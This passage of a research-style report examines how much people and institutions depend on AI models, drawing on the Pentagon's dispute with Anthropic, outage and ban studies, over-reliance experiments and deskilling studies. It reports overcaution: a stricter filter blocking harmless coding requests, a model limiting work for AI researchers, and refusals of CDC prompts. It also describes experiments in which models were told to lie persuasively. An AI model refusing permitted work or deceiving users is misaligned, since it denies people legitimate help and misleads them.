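*DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes Michael as saying it had been a mistake for the Pentagon to be "solely reliant on one model", because that model might also have fallen behind its rivals. That conclusion doesn't depend on who was right about the contract. Michael also said military users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT better than Claude and found Grok much faster, but he was defending his own decision. Another official told Vincent that Claude at home did in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. That official attributed the difference to the government platform's lack of an API and AI agents, so the comparison is weak evidence about the replacement models themselves.

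Civilian agencies, by contrast, could still buy Claude in September. The General Services Administration, which negotiates purchases for the whole government, was offering it for $1 per user, and Will (2026) reports in *Anthropic extends its GSA OneGov deal for Claude by one month* that the offer would continue until 31 October. FedScoop's *Anthropic faces different government responses as Pentagon battle continues* (2026) reports that the Commerce Secretary had suggested that Anthropic and the president were "in tune", even as Michael insisted that the Pentagon's label still applied. Access also varied within the security services, where parts of the NSA lost Mythos 5 in June, according to DiMolfetta (2026) in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute*.

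The court rulings added to the uncertainty, and an agency that tried to plan around them would have had to change its plans several times in eight months. Hegseth had labelled Anthropic a risk under two laws, so the company had to bring two cases. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the government-wide ban in March and ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it. In Washington, an appeals court upheld the label under the other law on 25 September, by two to one. In October, Anthropic asked the full court to reconsider, and the case was still open in November.

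The two courts also viewed the danger of relying on Anthropic differently. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the appeals judges took seriously the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during a military operation. Judge Lin found that Anthropic could not enforce its restrictions technically or see how the military used the model, and that the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are hidden. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026), Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the administration, argues that her ruling gives too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful uses.

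Both concerns can be reasonable. A supplier that can't switch off a deployed model can still decline to renew the contract or provide the next version, and a customer that depends on that supplier has little leverage. But in this dispute, the customer ended the supply. Contractors who had no part in the dispute were also affected. Hegseth also told them to stop doing any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military, but Judge Lin blocked that order.

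### Retirement and bankruptcy

Providers routinely retire old models because running them takes chips that could serve newer ones. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, then restored it for paying users within days after many of them complained. Businesses that used GPT-4o through the API kept access throughout.

When a provider announces a model's retirement months ahead, firms have time to test a replacement, so this is the easiest kind of withdrawal to prepare for. But every customer has the same deadline, so specialists who can recheck the software may be in short supply, and some firms may switch models without rechecking their software.

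Insolvency gives less warning. Character.AI, a companion service where people talk to invented characters, announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Investors had once valued it at over $1 billion, Futurism reported in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*. In early December, a buyer won the platform at auction for just over $32 million, subject to court approval.

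Character.AI's *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) says that the service will keep running and that users' data will move to the new owner, except for the accounts and data of users under 18. For most adult users, the main change is therefore who holds their conversations. TechSpot reported in *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* that the attorneys general had objected to a sale of those chats.

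That precedent is encouraging in one respect, because a bankruptcy court has a reason to keep a service running while it is worth more open than closed. It is a weaker guide to what would happen to a provider whose model is built into thousands of other products. Such a company would have enormous computing bills, and if it couldn't pay them, data centre owners might stop its service before a buyer appeared.

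A solvent provider can lose its computing power too. After SpaceXAI leased its Memphis data centre to Anthropic, Elon Musk wrote that SpaceXAI reserved the right to take back the capacity if Anthropic's AI harmed humanity. Willison (2026), in *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal*, presumes that Musk would decide what counts as harm and calls this a new supply-chain risk for Anthropic. Anthropic's customers share that risk, although they have no contract with SpaceXAI.

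### When the model stays but changes

Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a stricter filter. The filter blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but it also blocked more harmless requests than before during routine coding. Blocked requests went to an older model, Opus 4.8. Anthropic announced the change and notified users whenever it rerouted a request, so a careful customer could adjust.

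A restriction can also affect one group of users without others noticing. In June, Fortune (2026) reported complaints that Fable 5 limited what it would do for AI researchers and developers. Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor who tested it for other purposes, found it considerably better than almost any other public model he had used. Similarly, in 2025, the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic and its partners then worked with the government to make the model suitable for the agency's work.

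Faults can change a model without anyone intending it. In August and early September 2025, three bugs in Anthropic's infrastructure lowered the quality of some of Claude's answers. One bug sent requests to the wrong servers, affecting 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in the worst hour, according to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025). Users reported the problem, but Anthropic at first found it hard to tell their reports from the usual complaints, and its own tests missed it. A customer who only checked whether the service was running would also have missed this silent degradation.

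Some customers can avoid unannounced changes by using a fixed version of a model. Judge Lin found that Anthropic had no access to the military version of Claude once it was installed on a national security system, so the company could not have altered it there. But as with a downloaded model, existing flaws remain until the customer installs a new version.

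## How much do people depend on the models, judging by what happens without them?

Market shares and token counts measure how much people use a model, but not how much they would lose without it. Someone who asks ChatGPT fifty questions a day might lose less than someone who asks one, if the heavier user can manage perfectly well with a search engine. Outages, bans and suspensions give researchers a more direct way to measure that loss.

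### How an outage becomes an experiment

An outage is a natural experiment because it takes the model away from everyone at once, whatever their reasons for using it. Researchers can then compare the same people with and without the model. Comparing users with non-users is unreliable because the two groups may differ in their skills or in the work they do.

They still have to allow for other changes. Suppose some programmers finish 50 tasks a week with a model and 44 in a week when it is down, but that week includes a public holiday. If similar programmers who never used the model go from 50 tasks to 46, the holiday probably explains four of the six lost tasks:

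effect of losing the model = (44 − 50) − (46 − 50) = −2 tasks a week

Economists call this method difference-in-differences. It assumes that without the outage both groups would have changed by the same amount, which nobody can observe. Researchers run placebo tests, repeating the calculation for a period without an outage. If they still find an effect, the groups were probably already changing by different amounts for other reasons. A result near zero makes the assumption more believable but can't prove it, because something else may have happened to one group during the outage.

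The two lost tasks are an average over everyone who lost access. If only a third of the programmers in the first group were using the model, those users lost six tasks each on average. And if they switched to another model, the calculation measures only how much worse the replacement was. An effect close to zero can therefore mean either that people didn't need AI or that they used another model instead.

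### Nineteen days without Fable 5

The suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 suits this method because it began and ended for reasons unrelated to any one programmer's work. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) followed 297 developers who had used the model during its first three days on sale. Hua was testing whether models with higher benchmark scores get more done, but the results also show how easily these developers replaced one model with another.

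The data come from GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. A programmer proposes a change in a "pull request", and someone with authority over the project merges the change if they accept it. Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, can label a pull request with the name of the model it used. Hua's comparison group was 8,908 developers who used Claude Opus 4.8, another Anthropic model, and whose pull requests never named Fable 5.

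| Period in 2026 | Labelled pull requests that name Fable 5 | All pull requests merged within 7 days | All pull requests merged within an hour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| On sale, 9–12 June | 82.3% | 94.6% | 76.9% |
| Suspended, 15–30 June | 0.9% | 91.8% | 64.7% |
| Restored, 2–15 July | 26.9% | 90.5% | 60.9% |

During the suspension, 74.6% of the 297 developers' labelled pull requests named Opus 4.8. Hua averaged the share of labelled pull requests merged within seven days over the two periods with Fable 5 and subtracted the share during the suspension, adjusting for differences between developers and for daily changes that the control group shared. The estimated gain from having Fable 5 was 1.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval −1.4 to +4.3), which is compatible with a modest benefit, no benefit or a slight harm.

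The last column shows why it helps to look at both periods with the model. Merges within an hour fell by 12 points when Fable 5 disappeared and fell further after it came back, so losing the model may not explain the first drop. Hua's adjusted estimate for this measure, again on labelled pull requests, was zero (−5.8 to +5.8).

As a placebo test, Hua compared the suspension with the two weeks before Fable 5's release, when nobody had the model either. The difference was −2.6 points (−6.2 to +1.1). The range includes zero, but the difference is larger than the main result, so Hua could not reliably distinguish a benefit of one or two points from ordinary drift.

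This is good evidence that developers could replace Fable 5, but not that they could replace AI. Most of the labelled work moved to another Anthropic model in the same tool, and an outage of Anthropic's whole service would have taken away both the model and the tool.

The merge rate also had little room to improve, since it was already 91.8% during the suspension. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests, 95% were merged by their own authors and 90% had no approval from any other account, so a merge mostly shows that the author was satisfied. If Opus 4.8 had needed twice as many attempts to produce the same code, the merge rate might not have changed. Hua suspects that developers mostly give AI tasks that the older model could already do.

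The labels cover only part of the work. About 7% of the developers' pull requests carried one during the suspension, and even while Fable 5 was on sale, only 14% named it. When Hua repeated the analysis on all the pull requests, labelled or not, the estimated benefit was 0.5 points (−2.3 to +3.3). Weighting developers equally, rather than pull requests, raised the estimate to 3.6 points (+0.1 to +7.1). The typical developer may have lost slightly more than the very busy ones, though the equal-weight version was the only one with a statistically significant result.

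The developers each opened an average of 5.0 pull requests a day during the suspension, slightly more than the 4.8 before the release, but Hua had no reliable control group for this count.

### New programs wait, but old ones keep running

Programmers seem to lose more when a provider's whole service fails. Wu (2026), in *AIDA*, built a registry of 5,868 incidents at 30 providers between January 2025 and October 2026 and compared it with activity on Ethereum, a public blockchain where automated traders run programs that profit from small price differences between markets. The blockchain records the release of each new program and every trade it makes, so Wu could study how software was written separately from how it was used.

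On the day of an eight-hour disruption at Anthropic or OpenAI, the number of addresses releasing a new trading program fell to 67% of its usual level (49% to 92%). It was 66% two days later and 123% three days later, though that rebound could be chance. The four-day total was about 15% below usual. Traders seem to have postponed some releases, which made up for part of the drop.

The trading programs already in use made trades that exploit price differences at 99% of their usual rate while AI services were down. These programs have to act within milliseconds, and a language model takes seconds to answer, so they couldn't wait for one even on a normal day. Unlike a business whose software queries a model every time it runs, one that used AI to write its software can therefore keep serving customers through an outage, though its next version may be late.

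The same traders kept releasing other kinds of programs at close to their usual rate, which makes a general cause, such as a slow day on the blockchain, less likely. It is also slightly puzzling, because traders who need AI to write one kind of program would presumably need it for others. The other programs may have been simpler or largely copied. Wu can't see which traders use AI, and each address identifies only a digital key, of which one person or company may have several.

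One type of trade, liquidations, did become less common during outages, falling to between about a fifth and a half of their usual number. In a liquidation, a program sells the collateral of a borrower whose loan has become too risky. Wu does not explain the drop, but liquidations depend on sudden price falls, which may have been rarer on those days.

People may also keep some of a model's benefits when it is unavailable. Wu cites research by Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2025) in which customer-support staff who had used an AI assistant for several months kept their faster pace when it went down, apparently because they had learned from it.

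### Do investors trade less when ChatGPT is down?

Stock exchanges record trades to a fraction of a second, so researchers can study outages that last only minutes. *Does generative AI facilitate investor trading?* (Cheng, Lin and Zhao, 2025) examined eight ChatGPT outages between February and August 2023, which lasted from 18 minutes to four hours, and found that share trading volume fell significantly during them.

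Their university has published two figures for the size of the fall: roughly 10% of average volume (Chong, *Generative AI and the stock market*) and roughly 6% (Lee, *Accounting for AI in the stock market*). Either would be a surprisingly large effect for a chatbot less than a year old.

Other details support the idea that the ChatGPT outages caused the fall in trading volume. According to Chong, volume fell only about 30 minutes after an outage began, which suggests that investors used ChatGPT to digest information rather than to place orders. The effect was larger for companies with fresh news, when there was more to read, and for companies whose shares belonged to institutions that trade often.

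The fall in volume shows that investors were using ChatGPT, but it is weaker evidence of harmful dependence, because an investor who waits two hours to buy a share may lose nothing. Lee quotes Cheng as saying it is "unwarranted" to fear that one tool's outage would shut down the market, because large institutions also have competing tools.

*When ChatGPT Stops Talking* (Xiaoxue He, 2026) covers a longer period, with 21 full outages in 2023 and 2024 that lasted 101 minutes on average. It focuses on retail investors (individuals trading for themselves) and compares each five-minute interval of an outage with the same time of day on the previous five trading days, for the same share. During outages, retail volume was 5.6% lower and the number of retail trades was 6.3% lower.

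This design has no unaffected investors for comparison, because ChatGPT was down for all of them. If outages happened to fall on quiet trading days, the low trading would look like an effect of the outage. He therefore ran a placebo test, treating each outage as if it had happened a day earlier, and found no statistically significant fall in trading. The test provides only limited reassurance, because its result for the number of trades was 1.64 standard errors below zero, compared with 2.40 for the real outages.

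### Did ChatGPT make investors think alike?

Market-wide volatility, the part of price movements that affects all shares together, fell by 27.5% during the outages, while the part specific to individual companies fell by only 12.1%. From this, He infers that ChatGPT normally synchronises investors' beliefs, so that their mistakes push many prices in the same direction.

The inference relies on the same arithmetic as correlated failure. Suppose each of n investors misjudges a share by a typical amount of 1, and any two investors' errors have a correlation of r. The typical error of their average judgement is:

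√(r + (1 − r)/n)

If 10,000 investors make independent errors, each with a standard deviation of 1, their average error has a standard deviation of only 0.01, because most of the errors cancel. A correlation of just 0.01 between the errors raises this to about 0.1, ten times as much. ChatGPT could therefore move prices without making investors agree on very much.

Two other results fit this explanation. Trading patterns that researchers use as signs of disagreement became stronger during the outages, and shares moved together less. The strongest common movement within an industry accounted for 14.1% of the variation in five-minute returns, compared with 20.8% on the comparison days.

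A more direct measure gave less support to the idea that ChatGPT makes people trade alike. If it does, retail orders should be more lopsided, with mostly buyers or mostly sellers, when ChatGPT is available. The outages did not significantly change how lopsided orders were, although the balance between buyers and sellers did fluctuate more from one interval to the next. Investors' conversations with ChatGPT and their individual accounts were not available, so their beliefs are inferred from prices and orders.

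The size of the volatility effect is also hard to explain. A 27.5% fall in volatility removes nearly half of the market-wide variance, but trading by private individuals fell by only about 5%, and they make only some of the trades. Institutions may have reacted too, or the outages may have coincided with calm markets. The study has 1.56 million observations, but market-wide volatility is the same for every share at a given moment, so this result depends on 21 outages and their comparison days.

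Cheng and colleagues also found smaller price movements during outages, but interpreted them in nearly the opposite way. Prices move when investors learn something, so calmer prices could mean that fewer people were trading on real information. They found that trading with ChatGPT's help made share prices more informative in the long run.

Later price movements could help decide between the two readings. A price change caused by real information should last, while an overreaction should reverse. In He's data, prices fell after heavy retail selling and recovered within a few days, and the recovery was weaker when the selling took place during an outage. Prices did not reverse after retail buying, so the evidence for overreaction is limited to selling.

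Both readings could be right at different times. The working paper *Large Language Models, Price Discovery, and the Limits to Adoption* finds that prices took longer to reflect information during ChatGPT outages. In its theoretical model, markets become more efficient as investors start using language models, then less efficient as their shared errors outweigh the extra information. Lee reports that Cheng has a similar reservation, because the benefits appeared when relatively few investors used ChatGPT. Falling volatility during an outage therefore doesn't prove that the market would be better off without the models.

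### Italy's ban of 2023

Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT on 31 March 2023, and the ban lasted four weeks. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024) compared Italian programmers' work on GitHub in the four days before and the four days after the ban began. *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) reports that their study found no significant overall change in the quantity or quality of the programmers' output. Less experienced programmers did slightly better without ChatGPT.

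Bonabi and colleagues extended the comparison to run from eight weeks before the four-week ban to four weeks after it. They followed 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal, with the French and Portuguese users as the control group. Losing ChatGPT reduced productivity by 6.4%, measured by counting new projects, code changes and pull requests. It also reduced the uptake of new programming languages by 8.4%. When access returned, activities such as reviewing other people's code rose by 9.6%.

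The two studies likely reached different results because they covered different lengths of time. Programmers can spend the first four days finishing work already in progress, and losing help with planning and debugging may take weeks to affect their output. The studies also measured output differently, which may have contributed. The 6.4% is an average over all Italian programmers in the data, many of whom may never have used ChatGPT. If only a third had, the average loss per user would have been about 19%. Some programmers could also have evaded the ban or switched to another model, though Bonabi and colleagues concluded this was unlikely to have changed their results much.

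*Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) found that shares in the Italian firms most exposed to the technology did about 9% worse during the ban than shares in less exposed firms. Four weeks without ChatGPT can't directly explain a gap that large, because a firm valued at 15 times its annual profits would lose only about 0.5% of its value if it earned nothing for four weeks. If the ban caused the gap, investors must have feared a much longer ban or stricter rules later.

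Bertomeu and colleagues also compared financial analysts in Italy with foreign analysts who covered the same Italian firms. The analysts in Italy issued fewer earnings forecasts during the ban. The published version, *The impact of generative AI on information processing*, used software that detects AI-written text to confirm that these analysts had used AI less. This is convincing evidence of dependence because both groups were following the same companies and the same news.

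Even-Tov and colleagues (2025) found that correlation across investors' holdings rose during Italy's ban on ChatGPT and that their portfolios became more volatile. This seems to contradict the theory that ChatGPT makes investors behave alike. But the researchers measured what people owned, and people can own similar shares without trading them at the same moment.

These results describe an early version of ChatGPT a few months after its launch, before most businesses had built anything on it. They are useful as history, but the 6.4% can't be used to estimate the effect of a ban in 2026.

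### Four days without language models

Counts of trades and pull requests don't show how people cope without the models. *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) asked ten frequent users in South Korea to give up language models for four working days. Six were students, and the others included a DJ and a junior software developer. The participants wrote in an online diary whenever they felt the urge to use a model, and the researchers interviewed them afterwards.

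Some participants postponed tasks until the study ended or gave them up, and others accepted lower standards. One graduate student normally had ChatGPT correct English emails to a professor, but decided during the study that the English didn't have to be perfect. An English teacher was nervous to find how much longer it took to gather materials. Participants had generally underestimated how much time the models saved them.

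They were also reluctant to ask other people for help because they thought it would be a burden. Those who did ask sometimes found a person more helpful than a model. Several understood their work better when they had to do all the reasoning themselves, and felt more strongly that the result was their own. All ten said that using language models had held back their skills.

Oh and colleagues chose people who already depended heavily on the models, so the results can't show how common these reactions are. The study also had no control group and did not measure output. The participants knew the four days were coming, and one said she would not have taken part if she had had a coding assignment that week, because she had never done one without ChatGPT. She could not have opted out of a real outage, so even among heavy users the study probably understates the disruption.

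### What short interruptions cannot reveal

The effects of a long absence can't be estimated by multiplying the results for an eight-hour outage by the number of days. The daily damage could grow, because someone can postpone a report for an afternoon but not for six months, and the postponed work would pile up. It could also shrink, because six months is long enough to hire staff, buy other software or relearn a task.

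People in the studies could also use other AI models. The Fable 5 users had Opus 4.8, and investors who lost ChatGPT could try Gemini or Claude once those were available. He notes that such switching would make the measured effects smaller than the effect of losing AI altogether.

*Do LLM Outages Affect the Stock Market?* (LeCompte, 2026) describes a study by Lu, Xu and Vulicevic that could help measure the value of these alternatives. They classified outages of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini from March 2023 to November 2025 by whether one provider or several failed, then examined how share prices reacted to news. If investors switch easily, an outage at one provider should barely change the reaction, while a joint outage should change it more. Even a joint outage of all three would leave smaller providers and downloaded models running, so it would not show what happens when no model is available.

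Subtracting a control group can also hide systemic harm, which by definition spreads beyond the people who lose access, so some of it will reach the control group. Suppose Fable 5's users had all moved to Opus 4.8 and overloaded it, and everyone on it finished three fewer tasks a week. The control group would have lost three tasks too, and the subtraction would have removed that loss from the result. Hua acknowledges that Opus 4.8 may have slowed down and treats this as a disturbance to remove. That makes sense for comparing two models, but it leaves out part of the systemic harm.

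Finally, researchers have mostly studied programmers and investors, because GitHub, blockchains and stock exchanges keep detailed records. Much of what programmers and investors do can wait a few hours. But a clinic that normally uses a model to sort patients' messages might handle 999 out of 1,000 safely during an outage and miss the one about a heart attack. That would lower its average performance by only 0.1%, too little for any of these studies to detect.

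## Do people check the models' answers, and can they still work without them?

The harm a shared model can do depends partly on its users. If they notice a wrong answer, they can keep it from spreading. If they can still do the task themselves, an outage slows their work but doesn't stop it. Researchers have tested both abilities, and they have much stronger evidence that people miss errors than that they lose skills.

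### What counts as appropriate reliance?

Appropriate reliance means accepting a model's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Suppose three doctors each review 100 AI-written patient notes, of which 90 are correct and 10 contain a mistake:

| | Correct notes approved | Wrong notes approved | Approval rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Doctor who catches every mistake | 90 | 0 | 90% |
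| Doctor who approves nine in ten without reading them | 81 | 9 | 90% |
| Doctor who objects only to correct notes | 80 | 10 | 90% |

A manager who saw only the approval rate couldn't tell these doctors apart. Even a 100% approval rate would be fine if the model never made a mistake.

Researchers have several ways of measuring reliance, which *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* reviews. The simplest is agreement, or how often a person's final answer matches the model's. But this counts people who would have given the same answer anyway. The switch fraction avoids that problem by asking for an answer before the advice appears, then counting how often people change it to match. For numerical estimates, researchers use the weight of advice:

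weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If a doctor puts a patient's risk of a heart attack at 10%, the model estimates 30% and the doctor settles on 25%, the doctor has moved three quarters of the way to the model's estimate, which is a weight of 0.75. Judging whether that is too much requires knowing whose estimate was better.

These measures don't suit chatbots well. Someone who drafts a letter with ChatGPT over twenty messages never records a first answer, and may keep half of one paragraph and none of the next. A career question may have no correct answer. The paper suggests tracking how much of the model's text remains in the final version, whether people check its claims, and whether they achieved what they wanted, even if that takes weeks to find out. It also concedes that the known cases of harm are often isolated, and attributes this partly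 to the lack of good measures.

### How often do people accept wrong answers?

In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) ran five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants faced six hard questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could decline to answer any of them. The researchers deliberately chose questions that their model almost always got wrong.

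In the first experiment, people without the model declined to answer 36% of the questions, while people who could consult it declined only 6%. A later experiment with 812 people also measured accuracy. Those without the model got 28% right and declined 17%, while those with it got 10% right and declined 1%. If these are shares of all the questions, people got 55% wrong without the model and 89% wrong with it. Average confidence was also much higher with the model, at 75.9 compared with 29.6.

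Financial incentives helped a little. When participants gained 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one, those with the model asked for its advice less often and got 17% right, about half the 33% that people without it got right under the same incentives. In another experiment, the advice appeared automatically, as AI summaries do in search results. People without a financial stake then declined to answer 1% of the questions, compared with 35% when there was no advice.

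These results show how people react to a wrong answer but don't measure how often they get one. Several newer models answered most of the film questions correctly. Participants also had little reason to care about a turtle's colour, whereas a doctor might be more careful with a patient's notes.

People could perhaps learn from experience which models to distrust. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested this in four experiments, the first two with 123 and 128 students. Participants answered questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an adviser, in most cases a language model. Some models always argued for the right answer and others always for the wrong one. The table shows how often they persuaded people:

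| | Model always right | Model always wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Participants saw the correct answer after each conversation | 67% | 21% |
| Participants got no feedback | 38% | 48% |

Without feedback, participants did not learn to distrust the bad model. Jones and colleagues don't interpret the gap between 38% and 48% as a real preference for wrong advice.

Even with feedback, people were still easy to persuade when they were unsure. In the first experiment, after a model had been wrong four times in a row, 61% of participants still switched to its answer on a fifth question, the one they had felt least confident about, compared with about 40% expected by chance.

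The models were told to be as persuasive as possible and allowed to lie, so these figures probably overstate what happens with an ordinary chatbot. But the finding about feedback applies more widely. A doctor may never learn that a note left out an allergy, and people often ask a model about things they can't judge for themselves. If a model they had good reason to trust silently degraded, they would have no feedback to warn them.

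### Are experts any better at checking?

Experience only partly protects people from being misled by wrong AI answers. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of the medical evidence, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced readers and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones. However, 12 of the 40 test suggestions were wrong, a far higher error rate than that of systems in clinical use.

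A model can also err by leaving something out. Ten British breast-screening readers normally found 71% of a set of cancers, but they found only 39% when they used an AI tool that had failed to mark those cancers.

Training may not be enough either. In another trial, 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI reasoned less accurately when a language model gave them deliberately wrong suggestions. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may still have helped.

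People can also rely on a model too little. When fifty doctors worked through difficult cases, those with access to GPT-4 scored about the same as those without it (76% and 74%), while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The doctors with access must have missed or rejected a lot of good advice, unless they asked the model the wrong questions. Telling people to be more sceptical could therefore make some of them perform worse.

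People also follow wrong advice from other people. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy about as much whether they thought it came from an AI system or a human expert. But Jones and colleagues found that language models persuaded people 83% of the time, compared with 65% for human advisers.

### Does it help that many people see the same error?

One advantage of a shared error is that many people can notice it. If each user has a 5% chance of spotting a mistake and 100 users see it independently, the chance that at least one of them spots it is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%. If that person reports it to the provider and the provider corrects it, everyone benefits.

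A user who finds an error may not be able to tell how widespread it is. Sánchez describes a commercial model that predicted sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, in hundreds of US hospitals. When outside researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays, they found that it had missed two-thirds of the cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false alarms. Doctors saw the alerts one patient at a time, so they couldn't easily judge the model's overall performance. Anthropic had similar trouble interpreting users' complaints about Claude in August 2025.

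Over-reliance remains a risk even when models improve. Suppose a model's error rate falls from 10% to 1%, and users check less in response, so they accept 95% of its mistakes instead of half. The share of answers that are both wrong and accepted still falls, from 5% to 0.95%, so users are usually better off. But they are much less likely to notice if a faulty update pushes the error rate back up.

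### Do doctors get worse at finding growths without AI?

The best-known evidence of skill loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes growths that could become cancerous. AI software can mark possible growths on the screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (*The Lancet Gastroenterology and Hepatology*, 2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues followed 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021.

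In the three months before, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a common kind of precancerous growth, in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies. In the three months after, they used AI for only some patients, and found at least one adenoma in 22.4% of the 648 colonoscopies done without it. The fall was 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), or about one patient in 17.

The study had no control group of doctors who never used AI, so something else may have caused the fall. Poland suspended its national screening programme during the second period, and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. Colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may have been less thorough, and the mix of patients may have changed. The fall remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex, but that adjustment couldn't correct for workload. The centres with the highest initial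 detection rates also saw the largest falls, which could happen if those initial rates were high by chance.

Two other figures weaken the case for skill loss. The average number of advanced adenomas, which are more dangerous, did not change. When the doctors used AI, they found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, still fewer than before the software arrived. Heavier workloads would explain a fall both with and without AI. Budzyń and colleagues instead suggest that earlier trials may have exaggerated AI's benefits because exposure to it had already weakened the skills of doctors in the control groups.

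If AI did cause the fall, the doctors may have become less attentive rather than less skilled. They had an average of almost 28 years' experience and are unlikely to have forgotten in three months what an adenoma looks like. The immediate effect on patients is the same, but attention should be easier to recover than skill.

A later Norwegian trial found no lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. (Yuichi Mori worked on both studies.) The table shows how often they found a growth of at least 5 millimetres:

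| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's rate changed significantly after AI. But the trial doesn't rule out a fall to about 23% for experienced doctors, which would be nearly as large as the loss in Poland.

The two studies also differ in that the Polish doctors worked without AI on some days while still using it on others, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may be temporary. That would be reassuring if AI were withdrawn for a long time, but less so in a sudden outage, when doctors would have no time to readjust.

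Pedersen and colleagues also cite a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which detection without AI did not decline. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls this result "a reassuring signal". However, doctors may improve for other reasons over three years, which could hide a loss of skill. Some evidence suggests that training with AI can even help doctors learn. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors who trained with AI later performed better colonoscopies, but the study covered only six doctors and relied on existing records.

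### Do people learn less when a model helps them?

People who use AI while learning a skill may never learn to work without it. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, a randomised trial from Anthropic, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library that none of them had used. Half had an AI assistant that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

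The programmers with the assistant scored 4.15 points lower on a 27-point scale and were not significantly faster. The paper reports the score gap as 17%, and Techzine's *AI coding tools hinder skill development, research shows* gives average scores of 50% with AI and 67% without, but 4.15 points out of 27 is about 15%. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill a programmer needs to check a model's work. Programmers without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them themselves.

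How people used the assistant seems to have mattered a great deal:

| What they asked the assistant to do | People | Average quiz score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Write all the code | 4 | 39% |
| Answer questions at first, then write the code | 4 | 35% |
| Find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 24% |
| Explain concepts only | 7 | 65% |
| Write code and explain it | 3 | 68% |
| Write code, then answer questions about it | 2 | 86% |

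People who asked for explanations did about as well as those who had no AI. The groups were tiny, and people chose their own approach, so the more curious programmers might have scored higher anyway. The trial also lasted about an hour, so it can't show whether the programmers would have caught up after a month on the job.

Later studies are similarly mixed. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) tested people on logic puzzles before and after a phase in which they could ask AI for help. Those who asked did worse once the help was gone, though struggling participants may have been more likely to ask. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming website. Signs of AI use were associated with slower improvement, except among users who had qualified for elite contests.

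*To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (Choudhuri, 2026) surveyed 331 Microsoft developers, and 36.9% described using AI to do work that had previously been beyond their reach. Some said they had learned new skills, but the survey did not test whether they could use those skills without AI. In research by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, customer-support staff did keep their faster pace when their AI assistant was down.

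### How a society could lose the ability to do a task

A single doctor's lapse in attention is a small problem if there are plenty of colleagues who can take over. It becomes systemic if the whole profession loses the ability, which could happen in several steps:

| Step | Basis |
| --- | --- |
| People who use a model learn less about a new task | Observed in short experiments, but not in every study |
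| Experienced people do worse without the model | Observed in Poland, but not in Norway |
| Trainees become senior staff without ever learning the task | Inferred |
| Staff who could do it leave, and nobody replaces their skill | Inferred |
| Manual procedures lapse because nobody uses them | Inferred |

The inferred steps could happen even if nobody forgot how to work without the model. Suppose everyone in a department can do so at first, but 10% of the staff leave each year and their replacements never learn. After five years, 59% of the staff can still work without the model, and after ten years, 35%. The department's results may look excellent throughout because the model is doing the work.

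Records of how people use AI may not show whether they could work without it. An experienced programmer and a beginner who understands none of the code can look the same in a usage log. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that datasets on AI use contain millions of observations but don't measure learning, while the experiments that do measure it have at most about a thousand participants.

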